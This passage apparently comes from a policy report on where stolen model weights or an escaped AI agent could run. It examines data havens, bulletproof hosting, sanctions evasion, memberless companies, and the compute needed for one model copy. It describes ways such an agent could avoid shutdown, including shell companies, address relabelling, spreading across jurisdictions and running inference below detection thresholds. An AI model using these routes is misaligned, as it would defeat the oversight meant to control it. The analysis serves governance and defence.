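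Banks send their CRS reports once a year, which is often enough for a tax office because the tax is still owed when the report arrives. A yearly report on who had rented which servers would be of little use against an escaped agent, which could have moved many times before it arrived.

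## Data havens: HavenCo on Sealand and bulletproof hosting

Hosting companies are a closer precedent for AI havens than shipping or banking, because they rent out the machines on which other people's software runs, and some have made a business of refusing to switch it off. HavenCo, which opened in 2000, put its servers on Sealand, a sea platform whose occupants claimed it was an independent country. Within three years the company had almost completely collapsed. Bulletproof hosts sell server space on the promise that they will ignore complaints and police requests. They have been around since the mid-2000s and still operate, often using data centres in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands.

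*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) traces the phrase "data haven" to the 1970s. Governments had begun to pass privacy laws for databases inside their borders, and some companies responded by shipping their computers and storage media to countries with looser laws. Many governments then restricted transfers of personal data abroad. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to use encryption to make censorship unenforceable, took up the idea of building data havens.

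### A server room on a wartime gun platform

Two people from that movement, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where Hastings already ran a data haven company. They decided Anguilla was unsuitable because pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court order could shut a company down.

They chose Sealand instead, a 120-by-50-foot platform on two concrete legs, seven miles off the British coast. Britain built it for anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform stood outside British waters. Britain has since extended its waters past the platform, and neither Britain nor the United States recognises Sealand as a state.

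HavenCo's business plan forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. Its typical customer would be a company that wanted to keep records beyond the reach of a court order. Casinos and pornographers were also welcome, but the founders ruled out spam, drug money and child abuse images. Four armed guards would protect the servers. These would be kept inside one of the platform's legs, in rooms filled with nitrogen, so an intruder would need scuba gear. If attackers got in, the staff would turn off the server, perhaps destroy it, and refund the customer anonymously.

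HavenCo's founders worried more about Britain than about their landlords, the Bates family. They planned network links to several countries in case Britain cut one, and at worst they were willing to accept British law and run an ordinary hosting business. They thought the family was unlikely to break the contract, because "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand".

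Very little of this happened. HavenCo had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. Its server rooms were largely empty and were never filled with nitrogen. The cable to England was late, and the company that provided service over it then went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. HavenCo's backup satellite link carried 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection of the time. Attackers sometimes knocked the company offline for days by flooding it with traffic. Grimmelmann points out that the dot-com crash did more to cut Sealand's links than any government.

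HavenCo had also promised the Bates family large cash payments, assuming it would soon be profitable. When profits didn't come, the family's adviser began to interfere in technical decisions and customer inquiries. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur asked to stream films from legally bought DVDs, each to one viewer at a time. The family refused, fearing that the United States would push Britain to put pressure on Sealand. Lackey later complained that HavenCo worked under more restrictions than an American internet provider.

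That November the family agreed to take over the company, restructure its debts and let Lackey keep selling its services. Lackey handed over control of the servers. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his computers and still owed him $220,000. Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this, and says he too put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo for almost no return. The new management later banned copyright infringement and any pornography that would be illegal in the EU. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

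### Too little law

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, in *Who Controls the Internet?*, attribute HavenCo's failure to governments, which had power over the banks and other intermediaries it needed. Grimmelmann considers this explanation incomplete and argues that HavenCo "failed not from too much law but from too little".

HavenCo helped its customers evade national laws, but it relied on international law to keep Britain away and on Sealand's own law to protect it from Sealand. In practice, Sealand's law gave it no protection, because nobody on the platform could hold the Bates family to a contract. *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, Grimmelmann's short version of the argument for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, extends this point to business in general, arguing that property is never secure "if the government changes the laws out from under you". The founders had rejected Anguilla partly because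 its courts could close a company, but courts with that power can also enforce a contract.

The argument explains the takeover better than the shortage of customers. In the two years before the family seized it, HavenCo attracted ten clients, and its connection often failed. With a reliable cable and more casino customers, it might have met its payments and kept the family's support.

Thieves who took stolen weights to a place like Sealand would face the same danger, because they would have no court to complain to if their host kept a copy and threw them out.

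### How bulletproof hosts rent and relabel

Bulletproof hosts reduce this risk by not depending on any single place. According to *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by the security company Intel 471, pioneers such as the Russian Business Network relied on physical servers in countries with weak computer crime laws, but criminals now typically rent virtual private servers (shares of larger machines) from ordinary cloud companies. If police seize one, the host quickly redirects traffic to another.

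A bulletproof host may rent servers from a data centre through a company whose paperwork is in order, then rent them out to criminals, often through resellers. The data centre knows only its own customer, which looks like a small hosting business. When a victim complains, the data centre forwards the complaint to that customer, who ignores it or stalls.

Bulletproof hosts change their network addresses to stay online. An IP address is the number other computers use to reach a server. Companies hold these addresses in blocks, which they can sell, lease or transfer. If security firms put a host's addresses on a blocklist, the host switches to others. If a government sanctions the company that holds a block, the host can transfer the block to a new company and keep using the same machines. Some hosts also use fast-flux, which keeps changing the addresses behind a website's name so that investigators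 find intermediary machines instead of the real server. But every host needs an upstream provider, a larger network that carries its traffic to the rest of the internet.

Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised an "additional protection plan" in March 2026 for customers who were the subject of an official police request, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). Under the plan, Virtualine would move the customer to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and turn the server back on.

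### CyberBunker

Germany has capable police and extensive laws, yet one of the best-known bulletproof hosts operated there for years. In 2013 Herman-Johan Xennt, who had earlier run a similar business from a bunker in the Netherlands, bought a disused military bunker in the town of Traben-Trarbach. Data Center Dynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center* reports that Xennt told locals he would build a web-hosting business there. He did, and its customers included Wall Street Market, the world's second-largest online drug market. The people behind a large attack on Deutsche Telekom's routers in 2016 may also have used servers in the bunker.

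More than 600 police officers raided the site in September 2019. On 13 December 2021 a court in Trier gave eight people prison sentences, as DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021) reported. SecurityWeek reported that the main defendant received five years and nine months and that the lightest sentence was one year, suspended.

The court convicted all eight of forming and belonging to a criminal organisation, but acquitted them of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes that customers had allegedly committed through the servers, according to the Associated Press. The Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions on 12 September 2023. crypto.news' *Cyberbunker leaders face prison as appeal falls flat* explains that the case broke new legal ground because nobody had proved that the hosts were involved in the websites' business. German prosecutors can therefore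 win convictions against people who run a hosting service devoted to crime without tying them to particular crimes. It would be much harder to convict an honest data centre operator who didn't know they were running a stolen model.

The raid did not lead police to many of the customers. *Darknet operators of cyber bunker convicted and sentenced in Germany* quotes a senior prosecutor, Jörg Angerer, who said his office had opened 227 cases against them but had to drop most because it had no leads to their identities.

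### The sanctions of 2025

Police could raid CyberBunker because its operators and servers were both in Germany. Many other bulletproof hosts have operators in Russia, and in 2025 Western governments turned to sanctions against these hosts. US sanctions freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the target.

In February 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Zservers and Xhost, which it linked to the ransomware group LockBit, according to Daily Security Review's *Aeza Group Sanctioned by U.S. Treasury for Enabling Cybercriminal Infrastructure*. Zservers was Russian but kept machines in Amsterdam, where Dutch police took 127 servers offline the same month.

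The EU had less success with Stark Industries, which it sanctioned that May for supporting Russian cyber operations. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that Stark's owners, the Neculiti brothers, learned of the planned sanctions from the press about 12 days in advance. They moved many of their network addresses to a new Moldovan company, which investigators connected to the old one because it used the same phone number. In June the business reappeared inside the EU as "the.hosting", under a Dutch company. Recorded Future (2025), the security firm that followed these moves, concluded that "regional sanctions alone are insufficient".

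The United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, on 1 July 2025, along with two affiliated companies and four people. The security firm Silent Push soon detected Aeza's IP addresses moving to a different network. According to Gridinsoft's *Media Land Sanctioned*, Aeza's rebranding also involved a new British company called Hypercore, front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, and a new director. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November, according to The Record.

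A year later the Swedish foundation Qurium examined the effects of the sanctions. *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026) reports the findings in Russian. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026 Aeza International and a related company, NetCrafters, were using more than 137,000, over two thirds of which were held by eleven legal entities.

These figures make it hard to argue that the sanctions crippled Aeza. They don't show that sanctions made it grow, since much of the increase may have come before July 2025, and Qurium did not show that criminals use all the addresses. The lack of EU sanctions probably weakened the effect of the others. VSquare reported after the November sanctions that Aeza was still not on the EU's list and could keep operating in Europe.

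In November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a bulletproof host based in St Petersburg. Its owner, Alexander Volosovik, had served cybercriminals for about ten years, according to the Australian Federal Police (2025). Britain's National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the sanctions would make it harder for those criminals to plan and profit from their schemes.

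Volosovik's fast-flux service went down in late April 2026, about five months later. A customer complained on a criminal forum that it had been offline for days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471 then found the explanation in a Russian court record, which showed that a Moscow court had put him under house arrest in a case about illegal payments and fraud. Regular customers left. Nothing in the charges suggests that Russia was acting on behalf of the governments that had sanctioned him.

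In July American prosecutors unsealed a December 2024 indictment of Volosovik, two associates and two companies. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* alleges that criminals using their services targeted 42 victims in 21 states, with losses of more than $62 million. No court has tried the case. The department also says that Media Land had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States.

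### Virtualine and the servers in Limburg

In the latest case, US authorities announced on 27 October 2026 that they had seized Virtualine's web domain. Since January, police in three countries, among others, had been sending Virtualine notices about child abuse images on one customer's server, but it kept hosting the customer.

Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, cites payment data from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs. Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the criminal money that TRM saw going to bulletproof hosts in 2026. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44 percent of the direct payments and a sextortion scheme for nearly 17 percent. Several ransomware gangs were also customers, but accounted for less than 5 percent of these payments.

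TRM warned that a host that loses its domain is harder to find, but its operator may still be working and its servers may still be on. According to the Justice Department, Virtualine was still hosting a second website for the same customer when the seizure was announced.

On the same day, Dutch police seized about 50 servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg while investigating a bulletproof host that they did not name. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the machines stood beside lawful ones. The police obtained information on more than 3,000 customers, which gave them a better start than German police had after raiding CyberBunker. Nobody has confirmed whether the host was Virtualine.

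### What police can ask of one another

Police who want evidence from a server abroad normally have to request mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another. Their government sends the request to the other government, which checks it against its own law and passes it to local prosecutors or a court. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that replies commonly took six to 24 months, while a bulletproof host can move a customer to other servers in an afternoon.

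The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, deals with part of this delay. Each member must run a contact point that is staffed around the clock. Police can use it to ask another member to have data preserved as evidence for at least 60 days while the full request goes through, but preserving the data does not shut down the server holding it.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* adds that the network is open only to the treaty's members and only for specific police purposes. Russia has never joined the treaty. The restriction on purposes could cause problems if an AI agent broke into computers without anyone directing it, because police might struggle to say which person had committed a crime.

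Russia promoted a UN treaty as an alternative to the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and around 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It sets up its own round-the-clock network of national contacts and provides for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that governments could use these powers against dissidents. The treaty takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, not just signed it. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and took more than two years to get them.

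Assistance can work well between governments that trust each other. In October 2026 Dutch police seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian internet provider, at the request of the American authorities. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* treats the case as a warning about how exposed European networks are to American legal measures. The case also shows that a hosting company's nationality offers little protection when its server is in a cooperative country.

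Treaties are little help when a state refuses to cooperate. Сизов (2026) notes in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках* that Russia does not extradite its own citizens, so American police have had to wait for suspects to travel abroad. With few other options, the United States is offering up to $10 million for information about Media Land's links to foreign governments.

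### Where pressure worked

Much of the hardware in these cases was in well-governed countries. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* reports that Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation campaign, also ran from European data centres, many of them in Germany, rather than from Russia. HavenCo's satellite link suggests that this is because reliable power and fast connections are easiest to find in places that also have working police.

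Germany and the Netherlands acted without sanctions or threats once they knew which machines to seize. Russia presumably knew more about its hosts than anyone, but none of these cases shows it closing one at a foreign government's request.

Outsiders have had more success pressuring the companies that hosts depend on. After Qurium and the German newsroom CORRECTIV published their findings on Doppelganger, several upstream providers cut off the hosts involved. Other providers were slower to act. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* reports that a German network company drew criticism for staying connected to Aeza after the American and British sanctions, a decision its representative defended in public.

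Arrests have had mixed results. CyberScoop's *Russian trio indicted for allegedly running bulletproof hosting providers that spurred cybercrime* reports that American investigators had been working on Media Land since 2019. Volosovik's service collapsed only after a Moscow court confined him to his home. Russian police also detained people from Aeza, after an undercover officer bought mephedrone from a dealer on a drug market that the company had hosted for two years, but Aeza survived. A host that depends on one person appears to be more fragile than one with a dozen companies and a staff.

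Payments are useful mainly as evidence. TRM could see who had paid Virtualine and still can, because seizing a domain does not erase the public record of cryptocurrency transfers. None of these cases shows a host closing because its customers could no longer pay.

Only some of this pressure would apply to an AI system. If thieves ran a stolen model, police could trace their payments and arrest them if they travelled. An agent acting alone would have no staff to arrest, but it would still need an upstream provider and specialised chips, which a cheap virtual server does not have. If it rented those chips through a reseller and a shell company, the data centre might not know what it was hosting, just as the one in Limburg apparently did not.

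## Companies and software with no human in charge

People run the shell companies that bulletproof hosts hide behind. Since 2014, legal scholars have debated whether software could have a company of its own. A company can own property, sign contracts, open a bank account and sue, so an AI system that controlled one could rent servers in the company's name. The registrar would not have to recognise the AI system as a person, or even know that it existed.

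### A company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) pointed out that Bitcoin lets anyone with an internet connection hold and send funds without a bank. A program that stored backup files could charge its customers in bitcoin and use the proceeds to pay for its own storage and processing. A program could also run vending machines by paying people to install and restock them.

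Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, then looked for a legal form that would suit such a program. The best fit was the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners are called members. They can arrange its management almost as they like in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

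1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The last step is the controversial one. Under a model act that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern points out that this rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change. The founder could therefore use the agreement to override it. Only one state would have to accept this, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that registered it.

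Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected that courts would never allow such a company to continue. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Scherer also expected courts to reject the scheme as absurd.

Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a statute's operative provisions, and that New York's section on dissolution allows for periods when an LLC has no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit. As for absurdity, if a robot's LLC bought a house for $350,000 and the neighbours found out eight months later, when it was worth $390,000, it would be hard to say whom the robot had wronged or what a court should do with the house. Even if the court dissolved the LLC, the company would continue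 to exist while somebody wound up its affairs, which can take years.

Bayern and his critics are both predicting how judges would rule. Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but legislators allowed memberless LLCs mainly so that people could form companies before they needed them, which is very different from letting software run one indefinitely.

The founder could also get around an unfavourable ruling. One way is to set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Another is to pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote against everything. The crudest is to give a false name for the member. Bayern notes that operating agreements are private documents, so an outsider would have trouble discovering any of this.

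All these methods start with a human founder. An escaped agent would have to find somebody willing to help, or pose as a person online. Once it controlled one company, it could use that company to found others.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) agrees that software can control a company and considers this dangerous. A program with no company can extort bitcoin, but it cannot easily use the money to lease a building or open a bank account. Doing so under a false human name involves fraud that somebody may expose, while forming a company is legal.

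Bayern sees little extra risk in companies run by software, because software with one willing human collaborator can already do everything a company would let it do. LoPucki answers that most collaborators would refuse to commit some crimes, and that police can arrest those who do commit them. Unlike a human collaborator, software can also copy itself and form a new company for each copy.

LoPucki argues that governments could not prevent this because algorithms can lawfully control companies, companies can easily move between jurisdictions, governments cannot tell who controls a company, and competition between states for registrations makes reform nearly impossible.

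### Who may run a company

To test the claim about lawful control, LoPucki registered a Delaware corporation with no board of directors and put an LLC in charge. Delaware accepted the registration and, later, an annual tax report that named no director. So a registrar will let one company run another without asking for a human director. But LoPucki was the human behind the company, so the experiment did not show whether a court would accept software in his place.

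LoPucki also examined company law in eight other jurisdictions. All eight required a company to have an owner, but the owner could be another company. The table shows which type of company in each jurisdiction was most open to control by software when LoPucki wrote.

| Jurisdiction and company type | Who learns the owners' names | Humans the company must appoint | Can it move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
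| Cayman Islands LLC | Nobody | None | Yes |
| Ras al-Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | The public | None | Yes, by selling its assets |
| UK company | The public | One director | Yes |
| Chinese LLC | The government, for founders | One director and one supervisor | No |
| German GmbH | The public | One director | Yes |
| Japanese LLC | The government | One representative | No |
| Indian limited liability partnership | The government | Two designated partners | Yes |
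| Swiss LLC | The public | One managing director | Yes |

Six of the eight required at least one human to hold some position. LoPucki doubts that this requirement would achieve much because, except in Switzerland and China, these people seem to be mere agents whom software could hire and instruct. Firms already rent out directors who sign whatever the real owner wants.

A hired director gives the police somebody to question. LoPucki cites investigators who say that front men usually confess when the police come for them. A director who had dealt with an AI agent only by email might not know much, but could at least tell the police how the instructions and pay arrived.

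### Moving to another register

Companies can, for the most part, move from one jurisdiction to another. A company can form a second company elsewhere, sell it all its assets and then dissolve, and many jurisdictions also allow mergers or direct conversions across borders. The company's offices and machines can stay where they are. The European Court of Justice has upheld the right of a company registered in Britain to do all its business in Denmark, although its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Danish company law.

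LoPucki concedes that a government can still seize whatever the company leaves on its territory. This matters a great deal for an AI system, which needs a server more than it needs favourable company law. Moving the company's registration from Delaware to the Cayman Islands doesn't make the system any harder to shut down if its server stays in Virginia.

Software can protect itself better by copying itself into several jurisdictions than by moving between them. LoPucki imagines software that forms companies in ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning companies with no human in charge, and reasons that it could expect to survive in one. That is the average, but if the ten decisions are independent, there is still a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that it survives in none. The chance is higher if countries tend to act together, as tax havens did when the G20 threatened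 them in 2009.

### What registrars know about owners

Delaware sells more company registrations than any other state. It asks applicants to name the person or firm filing the papers, an agent to receive legal documents and a contact person. LoPucki found that none of these three has to know who the beneficial owner is.

Many people buy companies through formation agents, businesses that handle the paperwork and sometimes supply directors. International standards require these agents to obtain proof of a customer's identity, such as a passport. The political scientist J.C. Sharman tested this by asking 54 agents in 22 countries for a company without offering certified identification, and 17 were willing to sell one. Sharman bought two. One was a Nevada corporation whose formation papers did not mention Sharman. It obtained an account at one of the five largest American banks using an uncertified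 scan of a driving licence with an old address.

Sharman then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and others. Using invented names, they sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 formation agents in 181 countries. LoPucki reports that almost half of the agents did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and that 22 percent asked for no identity documents.

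*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that agents who set up companies in the classic tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the rules on identifying owners than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A likely reason is that rich countries had spent years threatening the havens with blacklists, while nobody could put the same pressure on Delaware or Nevada. An AI system trying to set up a company without identifying its owner might therefore have found it easier in Nevada than in the Cayman Islands.

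These results are more than a decade old, and a seller who replies encouragingly to an email might still ask for a passport before completing the sale. But the researchers did almost all of this by email, and an AI agent could easily do the same.

LoPucki was pessimistic about reform in the United States, where a bill to make companies name their beneficial owners had been before Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, and companies began reporting in 2024. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States, so American companies can again hide their owners from the federal government. Only certain foreign companies still have to report. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists the exemption as current.

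Requiring companies to report their beneficial owners would not stop software from controlling a company. But under the definition used by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a beneficial owner is always a human, so a company with no human in charge would have to either admit that or falsely name someone. If it named someone, investigators could check whether that person really ran the company.

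### Whether states compete to be lax

Registering companies can be as profitable as registering ships. In the mid-2000s Delaware earned more than a quarter of its revenue this way. LoPucki argues that states therefore keep loosening their rules to attract customers, and that a state that tightened them would lose business to the others. This competition would eventually leave no meaningful regulation.

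Blaszczyk disagrees in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, using the example of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs are groups that manage shared money through smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont have created special types of LLC for DAOs, which looks like the race LoPucki predicted.

The special LLC types for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are stricter than an ordinary LLC. Wyoming dissolves a DAO company if no natural person controls it any longer or if it takes no action for a year. Wyoming and Tennessee both require that people be able to change the smart contracts, and Vermont requires some human involvement. Lawyers have advised DAOs to avoid these laws, and several prominent projects have registered as ordinary Delaware LLCs instead. Blaszczyk concludes that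 there is no race to the bottom.

This is a good reply to the claim about competition, but it should do little to reassure anyone worried about the result. Blaszczyk argues that states will not race to deregulate because the ordinary LLC is already about as deregulated as a company can be, and cites Bayern's memberless LLC as evidence. The two agree almost entirely about how loose the rules are, and disagree about how they became so loose.

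The Wyoming rule shows that a legislature can require human control, but a founder can avoid the rule by choosing an ordinary LLC in the same state.

### Software that runs without a company

Some DAOs never register, and some of their organisers believe this puts them beyond the reach of the law. Courts have mostly responded by looking for the people involved. In 2023 a federal court in California gave judgment against the unregistered Ooki DAO. According to the regulator that sued, the DAO's founders had expected its structure to protect them from oversight. Blaszczyk describes another Californian case in which the court treated the holders of a DAO's voting tokens as partners. Partners in an ordinary partnership are each liable for all its debts, so token holders in an unregistered DAO can be personally liable for what it owes.

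This approach worked less well against Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. Several users sued. By then the developers had given up the ability to change or delete the main contracts, so nobody could turn them off.

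In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody owned them or could stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

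Governments could more easily act against the people who wrote the software, but convicting them did not stop the contracts from running. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, but could not agree on the more serious charges.

An escaped AI system would be easier to stop in one important respect than Tornado Cash, a small program that thousands of computers around the world keep copies of as part of running the Ethereum blockchain. A large AI model needs specialised chips that somebody owns. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not protect a server, which is plainly property. The system could still keep its money in a form that no bank can freeze, and use a service like Tornado Cash to hide where the money came from.

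It would need to earn that money first, and there is little public evidence that an agent can support itself for long. In 2025 Anthropic tested a business similar to Bayern's vending-machine example by letting Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude set prices, dealt with customers and ordered stock, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods for less than they cost. Newer models did better in a second trial later that year. Neither trial required the agent to pay for its own computing, so even a profitable shop would not have shown that the agent could keep itself running.

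Those models are now old, and today's are far more capable. An agent that made money by fraud would also face different costs and risks from one selling snacks. The shop's problems in early 2025 are therefore limited evidence of what an escaped agent could earn now.

### Refusing AI legal status

Some American states have responded by ruling out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars its government bodies and courts from recognising AI as a legal person.

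These laws would stop a judge from deciding that an AI system has rights of its own, but Bayern's method doesn't depend on such a ruling, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. Utah's law creating a type of company for DAOs took effect in the same year as its ban on AI personhood.

A more direct remedy would be to forbid software from controlling companies. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. LoPucki recommends a general ban on control by algorithms, along with direct regulation of advanced AI, disclosure of beneficial owners, and international systems for tracing payments in real time. The ban would be hard to enforce without disclosure, because a registrar that does not know who controls a company cannot tell whether a human is in charge.

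### Registering agents through human-owned companies

Arbel and colleagues propose the opposite approach, giving AI agents a legal identity through an "A-corp", a company that the agents run but identifiable people must own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their names. They would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for underfunding the company.

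The proposal is partly meant to address the difficulty of counting AI agents. One agent may launch dozens of copies, use models from several companies and shut most of the copies down within minutes, so a victim may be unable to tell which one caused the harm. Under the proposal, the law would attribute agents' actions only to their A-corp. An agent would use the A-corp's secret digital key to sign every action it took on the company's behalf. It could also issue limited permissions to others, for example to make purchases of up to $100. A bank or shop would check the signature against a public register in a fraction of a second, and investigators could later trace the signature to the human owners.

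Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to register voluntarily. Some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the car's operator. They therefore want the law to eventually require A-corp registration for AI agents that act in public, and to require businesses to check for it, as banks must check their customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

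They argue that this would make it harder for an agent running on escaped weights to buy the chips it needs. A cloud company could enforce a contract with a registered A-corp in court but would have no such protection with an unregistered agent, so most honest companies would presumably choose to sell their chips to the A-corp.

Bulletproof hosts would still serve unregistered AI agents, and their business would grow if the rest of the market turned those agents away. An agent running on hijacked machines would not need to buy chips. Registration would work best on agents that people deploy openly. It would still be useful, because an unregistered agent would be more conspicuous if most others were registered.

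The human owners are another weak point. A person could pose as an A-corp's owner for a fee, just as people now rent out their names as company directors. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. But a country that wanted the registration fees could adopt those standards and still accept stand-in owners, so other governments would need a way to check its register before trusting it.

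## Where stolen weights or an escaped agent could run today

A shell company might let an AI system sign up with a cloud provider, but the model would still need somebody's chips to run on. The number of chips it needs largely determines how many places could host it and how easily anyone could find it.

### The hardware for one copy

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. This figure is illustrative, because the leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and normally all of them have to fit in the chips' fast memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the eight chips in a standard server have 1,128 gigabytes. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the text the model is reading and writing, which limits how many long tasks it can handle at once. An operator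 who needed more memory could add a second server or store the parameters less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would fit on four chips, with some loss of quality.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly rents for 28 November of $2.95 for Nvidia's older H100, $6.88 for the H200 and $9.52 for the newer B200. The table applies these prices to the trillion-parameter model, assuming eight-chip servers that run all year.

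| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy | Total memory | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 1,280 GB | $47.20 | $413,000 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 1,128 GB | $55.04 | $482,000 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 | 1,440 GB | $76.16 | $667,000 |

The oldest chip is the cheapest, so thieves would not need the newest hardware. Prices are volatile, and the H200's rose 14.7 percent in a week.

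An agent would have to earn about $1,320 a day to rent a server with eight H200s. The $5,000 that testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 would have rented one for 91 hours, slightly less than the four days it had to make money. A thousand copies would need 8,000 chips and cost about $482 million a year, which is roughly what the email fraud in METR's 2024 scenario would bring in. Each copy can run several agents at once, so a thousand copies could mean many thousands of agents.

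### Why running a model takes less than training it

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, meaning a word or part of a word, of training text. Running the finished model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If developers train the trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, the totals are:

training = 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

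running, per token = 2 × 10¹² operations

Training takes as much computation as running the model for 60 trillion tokens. A server producing 1,000 tokens a second would need about 1,900 years to produce that many. To finish within months, developers spread the work over tens of thousands of closely linked chips. Thieves can skip this stage because the developer has already done the training.

Many of the proposed ways to detect AI work look for training, and none of the measures described here would single out one server running a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 possible controls on AI hardware. In one test, software that examined power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. Electricity meters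 can reveal a large cluster of chips, but an H200 server draws only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. The EU AI Act's strictest duties also depend on training, applying to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Where the chips are

Few countries could host the training of a leading model. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China has about 15 percent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

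Many more countries could host one copy. Gomes also cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The study uses the term "Compute South" for countries whose chips suit running models but not training them. Those chips would be enough to run a stolen model. The count leaves out private data centres. Many companies also rent out chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) used a sample of advertised prices from 34 providers for the H100 alone.

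Larger operations have fewer places to run. A thousand copies would draw about 10 megawatts before cooling, which requires a sizeable data centre and a contract with a power company. The operator could instead spread the copies over hundreds of small sites, but having more landlords makes it more likely that one will ask questions.

### Renting across borders

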